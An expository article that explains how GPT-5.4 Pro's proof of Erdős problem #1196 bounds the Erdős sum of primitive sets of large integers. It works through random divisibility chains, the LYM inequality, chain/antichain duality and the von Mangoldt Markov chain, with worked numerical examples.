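# How GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem #1196 works

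## The conjecture about primitive sets

Erdős problem #1196 is a number theory question about primitive sets, which are sets of positive integers in which no member divides another. In 1968, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a certain weighted sum over such a set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. On 13 April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, proved the conjecture in response to a single prompt from Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics.

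Price was giving the model Erdős problems on an idle Monday afternoon and did not know the history of this one, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, credits the model in *Erdős Problem #1196*. He lists the problem as proved, with a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Price and seven collaborators have since written up the argument for human readers in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026).

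### Primitive sets and where they came from

The primes form a primitive set, since a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. So do the whole numbers in (x, 2x], meaning those above x and up to 2x: the smallest multiple of a number, apart from the number itself, is its double, and the double of anything above x lies beyond 2x. The examples that matter most for the conjecture are the products of exactly k primes, counting repeats. For k = 2 these are 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and so on. If one of them divided a different one, the quotient would contain at least one more prime, and the larger number would then have more than k. (The set {1} is primitive too, but log 1 = 0 would put a zero in the denominators that follow, so everyone leaves it out.)

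Interest in primitive sets grew out of the much older study of abundant numbers, which are numbers whose proper divisors add up to more than the number itself. For example, 12 is abundant because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. Harold Davenport used sophisticated analysis to prove that the abundant numbers have a positive density, meaning that they make up a definite, nonzero share of all integers in the long run. Erdős soon found an elementary proof, and Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, traces the whole subject back to it. If the proper divisors of a number add up to at least that number, the same is true of all its multiples. Erdős therefore needed to consider only the numbers with this property that have no smaller divisor with it, such as 6, 20 and 28. None of these numbers divides another, so they form a primitive set, and Erdős could study the density of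 the abundant numbers through the multiples of that set. Mathematicians then began to study primitive sets for their own sake.

Sarvadaman Chowla, Davenport and Erdős asked whether every primitive set has density zero. In 1934 Abram Besicovitch showed that the answer is no by constructing primitive sets that contain almost half of all the integers up to certain points. *Note on sequences of integers no one of which is divisible by any other* (Erdős, 1935) gives a short proof that no primitive set can contain more than half of the integers up to 2n. Each of these integers is a power of 2 times an odd number. There are only n possible odd numbers, so among any n + 1 of the integers, two have the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger. Felix Behrend and Erdős also showed that every primitive set, including Besicovitch's, contains a share near zero of the integers up to other points,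 so the share can depend heavily on where one stops counting.

### The Erdős sum

Erdős used a weighted count instead. For a primitive set A, the Erdős sum f(A) is the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a, where log is the natural logarithm. For A = {2, 3, 5} it comes to

f(A) = 1/(2 log 2) + 1/(3 log 3) + 1/(5 log 5) ≈ 0.7213 + 0.3034 + 0.1243 = 1.1490.

The number 2 supplies well over half of this sum, but it excludes every other even number from the set. Replacing 2 with 4 lowers the sum to 0.6080 but allows 14, 22, 26 and many more even numbers to be added. Problems about Erdős sums are mostly about whether the numbers added after such a replacement can make up for the loss.

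The choice of weight makes sense because 1/(t log t) is the derivative of log log t. Summing 1/(n log n) over all the integers from y to z therefore gives roughly log log z − log log y, just as summing 1/n gives roughly log z − log y. In effect, the Erdős sum measures sets on a doubly logarithmic scale. On that scale the stretch from x to x^e has length 1 whatever x is, since log log(x^e) = 1 + log log x. All the integers from a thousand to about 143 million together weigh about 1, and so do all the integers from 143 million to about 10^22. All the integers between one million and two million together weigh only about 0.049. The total over all integers grows without limit, but extremely slowly, since log log of 10^100 is only about 5.4.

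In 1935 Erdős proved that a single constant bounds f(A) from above for every primitive set A. This is a strong restriction, because the integers as a whole have infinite weight.

Decades later Erdős asked whether the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set. Lichtman proved in 2022 that they do, with a sum of 1.6366.... The primes 2 and 3 contribute 1.0248 of this, while all the primes above x contribute about 1/log x, or 0.036 when x is a trillion. When only numbers above a large x are allowed, the primes' sum is far from the largest possible.

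### What the three conjectured

So how large can the Erdős sum be when every member of the set is large? The conjecture is that if A is primitive and all its members are at least x, then

f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1).

The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as x grows, at no stated speed. The original wording instead says that for every ε > 0 there is a threshold such that every primitive set lying wholly above it has an Erdős sum below 1 + ε. The same threshold must work for all primitive sets. For any single infinite primitive set, the statement is trivial because the Erdős sum converges, so the part contributed by members above x tends to 0 as x grows. The difficulty is that the set may change with x. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, a version of the question in Lean code, makes the order of the quantifiers explicit by fixing the error as a single function of x before the set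 is chosen.

Alexeev and colleagues date the conjecture to 1966 in their abstract, but Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi (1966), in *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, put forward a different one. It was about how many terms of a divisibility chain, a sequence in which each number divides the next, one can always find inside a set that is large on the doubly logarithmic scale. The conjecture about primitive sets of large numbers is in a survey with the same title, which the three wrote for a 1968 colloquium in Debrecen and which appeared in the proceedings in 1970. They wanted it as a tool, since they thought it would probably answer their question about chains.

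### Why the limit cannot be less than 1

The sets of products of exactly k primes show that no smaller number could replace the 1 in the conjecture. The smallest product of k primes is 2^k, so the whole set lies above any given x when k is large enough. Lichtman (2019) computed the Erdős sums of these sets in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture* and proved that they tend to 1 as k grows.

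| Number of primes k | Smallest member | Erdős sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6366 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1448 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0308 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.9973 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.98888 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.98875 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9910 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.9971 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.99976 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.999985 |

Lichtman computed these figures by writing 1/(n log n) as ∫ n^(−s) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity, and exchanging the sum with the integral. This leaves the integral of a function that computers can evaluate quickly using the Riemann zeta function, the sum of n^(−s) over all positive integers n. Adding up the terms directly would not work, because for k = 4 the terms up to 10^12 make up less than half of the total.

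The 1 comes from a calculation on the doubly logarithmic scale, u = log log n. By a classical theorem of Sathe and Selberg, the share of integers near n that have exactly k prime factors is close to e^(−u) u^(k−1)/(k−1)!, at least for u near k, where a correction factor in the theorem is close to 1. All integers together have weight 1 per unit of u. The Erdős sum of the products of k primes is therefore close to the integral of e^(−u) u^(k−1)/(k−1)! over all positive u, which equals 1 for every k. Almost all of the weight is near u = k, at numbers of size e^(e^k). For k = 20 these numbers have about a hundred million digits, so direct summation is hopeless.

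William Banks and Greg Martin had conjectured in 2013 that the sums keep falling as k increases. The table refutes this: they reach their minimum at k = 6 and turn upward. How fast they then approach 1 is known precisely, thanks to Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, who proved that the sum for k primes is

1 − (c + o(1)) k² 2^(−k), with c ≈ 0.0656,

where o(1) now means a quantity that vanishes as k grows. It has not vanished yet at k = 20, where c k² 2^(−k) is 0.000025 and the true gap is nearer 0.0000145. The formula shows that the sums rise from some point on, without telling us where that point is. Padhi (2026), in *Monotonicity of Erdős sums*, settled this in November 2026 with a proof that they rise at every step from k = 6.

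The limit cannot be as low as 0.9999. The products of 20 primes all exceed a million, and the sum over them is greater than 0.9999. For any higher starting point x, the products of k primes also exceed x and have a sum above 0.9999 if k is large enough.

### What the model proved

Before April 2026 the best upper limit for sets of large numbers was e^γ π/4 ≈ 1.399, where γ = 0.5772... is Euler's constant. Lichtman had obtained it in 2022 by refining the method that Erdős introduced in 1935. The true value thus lay somewhere between 1 and 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof puts it at 1, and it gives a rate as well. For every primitive set A whose members are all at least x, with x ≥ 2,

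f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

Here O(1/log x) means a quantity no larger than a fixed constant times 1/log x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured only that the error goes to zero, so this bound is stronger than their conjecture.

The error goes to zero very slowly, though. At x = 10^100, log x is about 230 and 1/log x is still 0.0043. Squaring x to 10^200 only halves it. Alexeev and colleagues report that Nat Sothanaphan, working with GPT on a variant of the argument, found that the constant multiplying 1/log x can be γ, up to a further term of order 1/log² x. If we ignore that further term, a primitive set of numbers above 10^100 has an Erdős sum of at most about 1.0025. Bringing the bound down to 1.000001 would require starting at numbers with about 250,000 digits.

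The examples have Erdős sums much closer to 1 than the upper bound is. The products of 333 primes all exceed 10^100, and by the formula of Gorodetsky and colleagues, their Erdős sum falls short of 1 by less than 10^(−95). Alexeev and colleagues think it natural to conjecture that the error term in the upper bound can be reduced further.

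## How a random chain of divisors bounds a primitive set

The conjectured bound must hold for every primitive set of large numbers, and these sets have little in common apart from the rule that defines them. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof uses one random sequence of numbers, in which each divides the next, for all of them, without sorting the sets into types. It bounds every primitive set using the probabilities that this sequence lands on various numbers.

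### Chains and antichains

Divisibility is a partial order on the positive integers, meaning a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank 6 and 10, since neither divides the other, whereas ordering by size ranks every pair. Divisibility satisfies the three rules of a partial order: every number divides itself, two different numbers cannot divide each other, and if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. The integers can be arranged in layers, with 1 at the bottom, the primes above it, then the products of two primes, and so on.

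In a partial order, a chain is a set in which every two elements are comparable, and an antichain is a set in which no two are. When positive integers are ordered by divisibility, the chains are divisibility chains such as 2, 6, 30, where each number divides the next, and the antichains are the primitive sets.

A primitive set is an antichain under divisibility, so it shares at most one element with any divisibility chain. If they shared two numbers, the smaller would divide the larger, and the set would not be primitive. For example, the chain 2, 6, 30 meets the primitive set {6, 10, 15} only at 6, and it does not meet {4, 9}.

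This fact alone limits a primitive set very little, because one divisibility chain leaves out nearly all integers. Each number in the chain is at least twice the one before, so the chain contains at most 333 numbers up to 10^100. The proof therefore averages over many chains.

### From hitting probabilities to a bound

Choose a divisibility chain at random, by any procedure at all, and let h(n) be the probability that it contains n. Now take a primitive set A. The random divisibility chain cannot contain two members of A, so the events "it contains a", for the different members a, exclude one another. Probabilities of events that exclude one another add up to at most 1, and therefore

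sum of h(a) over all a in A ≤ 1.

Suppose next that ν is a weight on the integers, and that for some number M the random divisibility chain hits every n with probability at least ν(n)/M. Then ν(a) ≤ M h(a) for each member of A, and adding these up gives

sum of ν(a) over all a in A ≤ M.

The random divisibility chain does not depend on A, so the same M works for every primitive set. If every element of A is at least x, the condition on h(n) only needs to hold for n ≥ x.

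For the conjecture, the weight is ν(n) = 1/(n log n), and M has to be 1 + o(1). The products of 333 primes lie above 10^100 and, as we saw, have an Erdős sum extremely close to 1. A random divisibility chain that gives a bound of M = 1.0025 for sets of numbers above 10^100 must therefore hit one of these products with probability at least 1/1.0025, or about 99.75%. The same is true for the products of 334 primes, of 335 primes and so on, so the chain must pass through almost every one of these layers.

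### Lubell's argument on the divisors of 30

David Lubell used the averaging argument in his 1966 paper *A Short Proof of Sperner's Lemma*, for families of sets in which no set contains another. His argument carries over to the divisors of a product of distinct primes, since each divisor corresponds to a set of primes.

Suppose a random chain of divisors starts at 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The first step divides 30 by 2, 3 or 5, each with probability 1/3. The second step divides the result by one of its two prime factors, each with probability 1/2. The third step divides by the remaining prime, which gives 1.

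| Divisor | How the process reaches it | Hitting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | starts there | 1 |
| 15 | from 30, dividing by 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | from 30, dividing by 3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | from 30, dividing by 5 | 1/3 |
| 5 | from 15 or 10 | 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 3 | from 15 or 6 | 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 2 | from 10 or 6 | 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 1 | from 5, 3 or 2 | 1 |

The hitting probabilities of the antichain {6, 10, 15} add up to exactly 1, since the process always moves to one of these three numbers on its first step. For the antichain {2, 15} they add up to 2/3, because two of the six equally likely routes miss the set: 30 → 10 → 5 → 1 and 30 → 6 → 3 → 1.

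The table also shows that a primitive set can contain at most three divisors of 30. Apart from {1} and {30}, every primitive set of these divisors contains only divisors with hitting probability 1/3. Four of these probabilities would add up to 4/3, which is impossible.

For a product of N distinct primes, the process passes through exactly one divisor with k primes for each k from N down to 0. There are C(N, k) such divisors, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N primes, and by symmetry the process is equally likely to hit any of them. Each therefore has hitting probability 1/C(N, k). If k(a) is the number of primes that divide a, then for every primitive set A of divisors,

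sum of 1/C(N, k(a)) over all a in A ≤ 1.

This is the LYM inequality, named after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin. They found it independently, Yamamoto in 1954 and Meshalkin in 1963, according to the website Theorem of the Day. It implies a theorem that Sperner published in 1928. C(N, k) is largest when k is half of N, rounded down if necessary, so every term of the sum is at least 1 divided by that largest value. Since the sum is at most 1, the number of members of A is at most the largest value of C(N, k). For example, the product of the first ten primes, 6,469,693,230, has 1,024 divisors, but a primitive set can contain at most C(10, 5) = 252 of them.

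Lubell's argument used counts instead of the probabilities above. A set of N elements can be built up one element at a time in N! orders, and exactly k!(N − k)! of them pass through a given subset of k elements. If no set in a family contains another, no order passes through two of them, so the counts for all the sets in the family add up to at most N!. Dividing each count by N! gives the hitting probability. Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalizations of Lubell's. According to a comment on Bloom's website, the approach is called the "Lubell method" in many of the later runs in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem again.

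Lubell's random rule does not work for Erdős sums, because its chain hits 2 and 5 equally often, whereas the weight 1/(n log n) is almost six times as large at 2 as at 5. This weight needs a different random divisibility chain, and it is not obvious that a suitable one exists.

### Why a suitable random chain must exist

For the divisors of 30 above 1, we can find one by hand. The primitive set {2, 3, 5} has an Erdős sum of 1.1490, so M cannot be smaller than that. The other divisors have much smaller weights: 0.0930 for 6, 0.0434 for 10, 0.0246 for 15 and 0.0098 for 30. Now choose one of three divisibility chains at random:

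- 2, 6, 30 with probability 0.628
- 3, 15, 30 with probability 0.264
- 5, 10, 30 with probability 0.108

These probabilities are the weights of 2, 3 and 5 divided by 1.1490, so the chain hits each of the three primes with exactly the required probability. It hits the other divisors with much higher probability than required. For example, the required probability for 6 is only 0.0930/1.1490 = 0.081, and the chain hits it with probability 0.628. So none of the 18 primitive sets of divisors of 30 above 1 has an Erdős sum greater than 1.1490, and we did not have to check them one by one.

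If a weight ν sums to at most M over every antichain, this bound can always be proved with a random chain, because there is one that hits each element n with probability at least ν(n)/M. This equivalence is called chain/antichain duality.

The main ingredient comes from Richard Stanley's *Two Poset Polytopes* (1986). For a finite partial order, Stanley considered all the ways to assign a number g(x) ≥ 0 to each element x so that the numbers along every chain add up to at most 1. These assignments form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces in as many dimensions as there are elements, which Stanley called the chain polytope. An antichain corresponds to the assignment with g = 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere. Stanley proved that the antichain assignments are exactly the corners of the polytope, so every other assignment is a weighted average of them. For instance, when 2, 3 and 6 are ordered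 by divisibility, giving 1/2 to each number makes the totals along the chains 2, 6 and 3, 6 equal to 1. This assignment is the average of the assignments for the antichains {2, 3} and {6}.

To find the antichains in general, let t(x) be the largest total of g along any chain with x at the top, and assign x the interval from t(x) − g(x) to t(x). Every interval lies between 0 and 1. If x is below y in the order, y's interval starts at or after the end of x's, so the two do not overlap. For a random point between 0 and 1, the elements whose intervals contain it form an antichain, and x is among them with probability g(x).

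Suppose, then, that ν sums to at most M over every antichain. Every g in the polytope is an average of antichains, so the sum of g(x)ν(x) is also at most M. Maximizing this sum is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints, here one for each chain. Its dual problem, which has the same optimal value, is to put a mass on each chain so that the chains through each x together carry a mass of at least ν(x) and the total mass is as small as possible. The smallest total is therefore at most M, and dividing every mass by that total gives the probabilities of a random chain. In a May 2026 blog post about his paper with Price and others, the mathematician Terence Tao uses a standard compactness argument to pass from finite to infinite partial orders.

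So if the conjecture is true, some random divisibility chain proves it. Proving a statement about all primitive sets therefore becomes a search for one object, which anyone can check once it is found. A commenter on Bloom's website accordingly described the proof as a "dual certificate for the divisibility poset" (a poset is a partially ordered set).

But duality doesn't help with the search. The argument assumes the bound, so it cannot prove it, and it shows that the masses exist without giving a formula for them. A computer can find optimal masses for the integers in a finite range, as we did for the divisors of 30, but the conjecture covers every x, so a proof needs a rule that works for all large numbers.

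### Markov chains

GPT-5.4 Pro's rule is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. ("Chain" has a different meaning here than in "divisibility chain".) The random division of 30 is an example. From 6 it goes to 2 or 3 with equal probability, whatever number came before 6.

To define such a process on the integers, we choose a probability P(n → n/q) of dividing n by q for each n > 1 and each divisor q > 1 of n. For each n, these probabilities must add up to 1. The process stops at 1. Since every step leads to a divisor, the numbers it visits form a divisibility chain, and the bound on primitive sets applies. A process that runs upward, multiplying at each step, works equally well.

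A Markov chain is convenient because it lets us find h(n) from only the probabilities of single steps and a formula that relates h(n) to the values of h at multiples of n. For a general random divisibility chain, we would have to assign a probability to each complete sequence of numbers, then add up the probabilities of all the sequences through n.

Requiring the random chain to be a Markov chain also does not restrict the hitting probabilities we can achieve. Suppose a random divisibility chain is 60, 6, 2 or 42, 6, 3, each with probability 1/2. Its step from 6 depends on where it started, so it is not a Markov chain. We can replace it with a Markov chain that starts at 60 or 42 with equal probability, goes to 6, and then goes to 2 or 3 with equal probability, regardless of where it started. The new chain sometimes produces new sequences, such as 60, 6, 3, but it hits every number with the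 same probability as before. The same replacement works for any random divisibility chain.

In general, though, the resulting step probabilities would be irregular and different for each n, and one could compute them only after finding the random divisibility chain in some other way. Duality does not imply that a simple rule for the steps should come close to the best possible M. Alexeev and colleagues regard it as an insight beyond duality that Markov chains can be highly efficient for divisibility, especially ones related to the von Mangoldt function.

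### Starting mass and hitting mass

A process that starts at 30 can only reach divisors of 30, so covering all the large numbers that a primitive set might contain requires many starting points. Alexeev and colleagues therefore give each integer n a starting mass b(n) ≥ 0, and the process moves this mass from n to its divisors. The hitting mass h(n) is the total starting mass that passes through n, including any that starts there. The starting masses need not add up to 1, but when they do, h(n) is the probability of hitting n.

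Mass can arrive at n only by starting there or by coming from a multiple of n in one step. This gives the formula

h(n) = b(n) + sum of h(nq) P(nq → n) over all q ≥ 2.

For example, take the rule that divides n by one of its distinct prime factors, each with equal probability, and start with mass 1 at 30 and mass 1/2 at 12. Dividing 30 by 2, 3 or 5 moves a third of its mass to each of 15, 10 and 6. Dividing 12 by 2 or 3 moves half of its mass to each of 6 and 4. The hitting mass of 6 is therefore 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12, while 10 and 15 have 1/3 each and 4 has 1/4.

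Each portion of starting mass can pass through a primitive set at most once, whichever route it takes. Hence, for every primitive set A of numbers above 1,

sum of h(a) over all a in A ≤ total starting mass.

In the example the total starting mass is 3/2. The primitive set {4, 6, 10, 15} has a hitting mass of 1/4 + 7/12 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3/2, the largest possible, because all the mass passes through products of two primes.

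The total starting mass now replaces M. Proving the bound for sets of numbers that are at least x requires a rule and starting masses that give every n ≥ x a hitting mass of at least 1/(n log n), with a total starting mass of only 1 + O(1/log x). GPT-5.4 Pro used the von Mangoldt chain, whose step probabilities come from a classical identity for log n.

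## The von Mangoldt identity as a rule for random division

The identity splits log n into one piece for each prime factor of n, and its proof takes a few lines. Scientific American described the formula as well known in related parts of mathematics, though nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question.

### The identity and its proof

The von Mangoldt function Λ (a capital lambda) is defined by Λ(q) = log p if q is a power of a prime p, including p itself, and Λ(q) = 0 for every other positive integer q, including 1. For example, Λ(8) is log 2, not log 8, because 8 is a power of 2. From q = 1 to q = 10, the values of Λ(q) are 0, log 2, log 3, log 2, log 5, 0, log 7, log 2, log 3 and 0.

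The identity holds for every positive integer n:

sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n = log n.

To prove it, take a prime p that divides n exactly a times. The powers of p among the divisors of n are p, p², ..., p^a. Each contributes log p, so together they contribute a log p, which is log(p^a). Divisors that are not prime powers contribute nothing. Since n is the product of the p^a over all its primes, the contributions add up to log n.

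For example, 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 has 24 divisors, but only six of them are powers of primes: 2, 4, 8, 3, 9 and 5. They contribute log 2 three times, log 3 twice and log 5 once, which add up to log(2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5) = log 360.

*An expository review of the Chebyshev-Sylvester method in prime number theory* (2025) presents the identity as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic in additive form, which states that every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. The proof above relies on this uniqueness when it assumes that the only prime powers dividing n are those visible in its factorization.

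The identity forces 2, 4 and 8 to have the same value. Suppose the values of a function w over the divisors of n add up to log n for every n. Taking n = 1 gives w(1) = 0, and then n = 2 and n = 3 give w(2) = log 2 and w(3) = log 3. The divisors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, so w(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2. Similarly, w(6) = log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. Continuing in this way determines every value, and the result is Λ.

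### What mathematicians used it for

Pafnuty Chebyshev built his work on prime numbers in the early 1850s on this identity, decades before the function had its present name. He studied the running total ψ(x), the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x. If we add up the identity for every n from 1 to x, the logarithms on the right combine into log(x!), and regrouping the left-hand side gives the formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev theorems on prime numbers*:

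log(x!) = ψ(x) + ψ(x/2) + ψ(x/3) + ...

Stirling's formula estimates x! very accurately without using any knowledge of primes. The equation therefore turns information about factorials into information about ψ, and then about the number of primes up to x. Chebyshev concluded that this number, divided by x/log x, stays between about 0.921 and 1.106, up to an error that tends to zero as x grows. As *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev* (2021) recounts, this was enough to prove Bertrand's postulate, that there is always a prime between a number and its double.

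Hans von Mangoldt proposed the function in 1894, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mangoldt function*. In the same year he found an expression for ψ that was a major step toward proving the prime number theorem, which states that Chebyshev's ratio tends to 1, or equivalently that the average value of Λ up to x tends to 1. According to *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, the main remaining step was to show that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part 1.

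The link with the zeta function comes from the same identity. For every s > 1,

sum of Λ(q)/q^s over all q = −ζ′(s)/ζ(s),

where ζ′ is the derivative of ζ. To see this, multiply the left-hand side by ζ(s), the sum of 1/m^s over all m. The terms with qm = n add up to 1/n^s times the sum of Λ(q) over the divisors of n, which is (log n)/n^s. Summing (log n)/n^s over all n gives −ζ′(s).

The identity is textbook material. A proof of it appears in mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics for Lean, under the description "classical summation property". So when Alexeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since Erdős's 1935 paper, they cannot mean the identity.

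Mathematicians had even used it in arguments about random numbers. *Azar y Aritmetica* (2009), a set of notes in Spanish on chance and arithmetic, takes a random integer n between 1 and N. The average of log n is log N + O(1), where O(1) is an error that stays bounded. On the other side of the identity, a given q divides n with probability close to 1/q, so it contributes about Λ(q)/q to the average. Comparing the two sides gives

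sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to N = log N + O(1),

an estimate usually credited to Franz Mertens. Chebyshev's bound on ψ keeps the rounding errors under control.

In that argument n is random and each q is fixed, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro's proof fixes n and chooses q at random. The identity had not previously been used this way, to generate random divisibility chains for bounding primitive sets.

### The von Mangoldt chain

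For n > 1, dividing both sides of the identity by log n gives

sum of Λ(q)/log n over all divisors q of n = 1.

The terms are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The von Mangoldt chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n and stops when it reaches 1. Since Λ(1) = 0, the chain never stays at a number above 1.

We can picture log n as the length of a stick made of one piece of length log p for each prime factor p of n, counting repeats. For 12, the pieces have lengths 0.693, 0.693 and 1.099. We choose a random point on the stick. If it falls on the piece for 3, we divide 12 by 3. If it falls on the first piece for 2, we divide by 2, and if it falls on the second, we divide by 4.

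Large primes have longer pieces, so the process tends to remove them earlier. From 202 = 2 × 101, it removes 101 with probability 0.869 and 2 with probability 0.131. Tao notes in his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues that the process favors the largest prime factor without insisting on it. (Earlier work on primitive sets implicitly used a rule that always removes the largest prime.)

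This preference reduces the mismatch at 2 and 5 that ruled out Lubell's rule. From 30, the von Mangoldt chain also starts by removing 2, 3 or 5, but with probabilities 0.204, 0.323 and 0.473. It hits 2 with probability 0.516 and 5 with probability 0.180. The ratio of these probabilities, 2.9, is about half of what the weight 1/(n log n) requires, but 30 is only one possible starting point.

We can make many other rules of this type by choosing any weights w(q) ≥ 0, adding them up over the divisors of n to get a total C(n), and dividing n by each divisor q with probability w(q)/C(n). A commenter on Bloom's website described this construction while trying to reconstruct the model's reasoning. For most choices of w, C(n) depends on how n factorizes. With w = Λ, C(n) is log n, which depends only on the size of n and also appears in the weight 1/(n log n).

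The numbers 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and 213 = 3 × 71 are almost the same size but have different numbers of prime factors. A rule that chooses each distinct prime factor with equal probability removes 3 from 210 with probability 1/4 and from 213 with probability 1/2. The von Mangoldt chain removes 3 with probability 0.2055 from 210 and 0.2049 from 213.

### From 12 down to 1

The number 12 is small enough to follow every route. Its logarithm is 2.485, and the first step has three possible results:

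- division by 2 leads to 6, with probability log 2/log 12 = 0.279
- division by 3 leads to 4, with probability log 3/log 12 = 0.442
- division by 4 leads to 3, with probability log 2/log 12 = 0.279

The process moves from 6 to 3 with probability log 2/log 6 = 0.387 and from 6 to 2 with probability log 3/log 6 = 0.613. From 4 it moves to 2 or directly to 1, each with probability 1/2, because Λ(2) = Λ(4). From 2 or 3 it can only move to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the following table.

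| Route | Probability | Where it meets {3, 4} | Where it meets {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 | nowhere |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 | nowhere | 2 |
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 | 3 | 3 |

The sets {3, 4} and {2, 3} are both primitive, so no route hits either of them twice. The process hits 3 with probability 0.279 + 0.108 = 0.387, 4 with probability 0.442, and 2 with probability 0.221 + 0.171 = 0.392. It therefore hits {3, 4} with probability 0.387 + 0.442 = 0.829 and {2, 3} with probability 0.392 + 0.387 = 0.779.

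### Jumping over a primitive set

The route that misses {3, 4} is 12 → 6 → 2 → 1. It removes one prime at each step, so it misses the set by passing through other divisors, not by skipping any. Two of the routes from 30 missed {2, 15} in the same way under Lubell's rule.

The route 12 → 4 → 1 misses {2, 3} for another reason. A process that started at 12 and removed one prime at a time would have to land on 2 or 3 just before reaching 1, because they are the only primes that divide 12. The von Mangoldt chain can jump over both by dividing 4 by 4. It can also jump over {4, 6}, the divisors of 12 with exactly two prime factors (counting repeats), by going straight from 12 to 3. Tao calls this ability to jump a "slight defect" of the chain.

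The defect is worst for powers of 2. From 1024 = 2^10, the process divides by 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1024, each with probability 1/10, so its first step removes just one factor of 2 only a tenth of the time. The process reaches 2 with probability only 1/2, although every route that removes one prime at a time must pass through it.

Jumps, the steps that remove a square or higher power of a prime, are much rarer for most large numbers than for powers of 2. A jump requires a repeated prime factor, and the repeated prime factors of a large number n are usually small, so they account for little of log n. For j ≥ 2, the power p^j divides one in every p^j integers, and when it divides n it contributes log p to the total of log n. Adding up (log p)/p^j over all primes p and all j ≥ 2 gives about 0.755. Near 10^100, where log n is about 230, the average probability that the next step is a jump is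 therefore about 0.755/230, or 0.33%.

Jumps cannot make the upper bound false, because its proof only requires the process to meet a primitive set *at most* once. Jumping over a set only lowers the probability of hitting it. For {2, 3}, that probability is 0.779, whereas it would be 1 without jumps. No random chain is certain to hit every primitive set anyway, since a primitive set may consist of a single number.

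Jumps can still weaken the bound on the Erdős sum. Mass that jumps past n does not count toward the hitting mass required at n, and extra starting mass has to make up any shortfall. This raises the total mass and therefore the bound. The increase does not matter for the conjecture because it fits within the O(1/log x) error.

Alexeev and colleagues suspect that the von Mangoldt chain's jumps make it less than ideal for reducing the error much further. They also reprove that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. That proof needs an exact bound, so they adjust the chain to prevent it from jumping over the primes.

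## Why the weight 1/(n log n) is almost preserved

If every integer n ≥ 2 starts with mass 1/(n log n) and the von Mangoldt chain takes one step from each, all the mass at n moves to smaller numbers and new mass arrives from the multiples of n. For large n these two amounts are almost equal, so the step barely changes the mass at n. The proof depends on this near-balance as much as on the random division.

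### Inflow and outflow

The chain moves from nq to n with probability Λ(q)/log(nq). Multiplying this by the weight of nq and adding over all q ≥ 2 gives the inflow to n:

inflow to n = sum of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) over all q ≥ 2.

One logarithm in the denominator comes from the weight and the other from the step probability. For example, 6 has weight 0.0930. The number 12 has weight 0.0335 and moves to 6 with probability 0.279, so it contributes 0.0094. The number 18 contributes 0.0073, 24 contributes 0.0029, and 30 contributes 0.0046. The number 36 contributes nothing because Λ(6) = 0. Together, all the multiples of 6 contribute about 0.0707, or 76% of the weight of 6.

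Alexeev and colleagues call a weight ν invariant for a downward Markov chain if the inflow to every n equals ν(n), and sub-invariant if the inflow to every n is at most ν(n). (In Tao's blog post on their paper, the inequality is reversed, which would make the starting masses in the proof negative.) The weight 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant for the von Mangoldt chain on the integers from 2 up, and nearly invariant for large n. A slightly different weight is exactly invariant.

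### Why this power of the logarithm

A rough calculation on the logarithmic scale shows why the weight should balance. The sum of 1/n over the integers n with log n between v and v + dv is about dv, so their total weight is about dv/v.

The chain divides n by q, which lowers the logarithm from log n to log n − log q. On average over large n, log q is spread almost evenly between 0 and log n, as a comment on Bloom's website notes. A step from v therefore lands at a roughly uniform random point between 0 and v, with density 1/v. The mass arriving near a point w comes from all the points above it, and its density is

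∫ (1/v)(1/v) dv, with v running from w to infinity, = 1/w.

This is the density the weight had at w before the step.

Inflow and outflow approximately balance only when the logarithm has exponent 1. If the weight is 1/(n (log n)^a) for some a > 0, the same calculation gives an inflow of about 1/a times the weight. With a = 2, the inflow replaces only about half of the lost mass, and with a = 1/2, about twice as much mass arrives as leaves.

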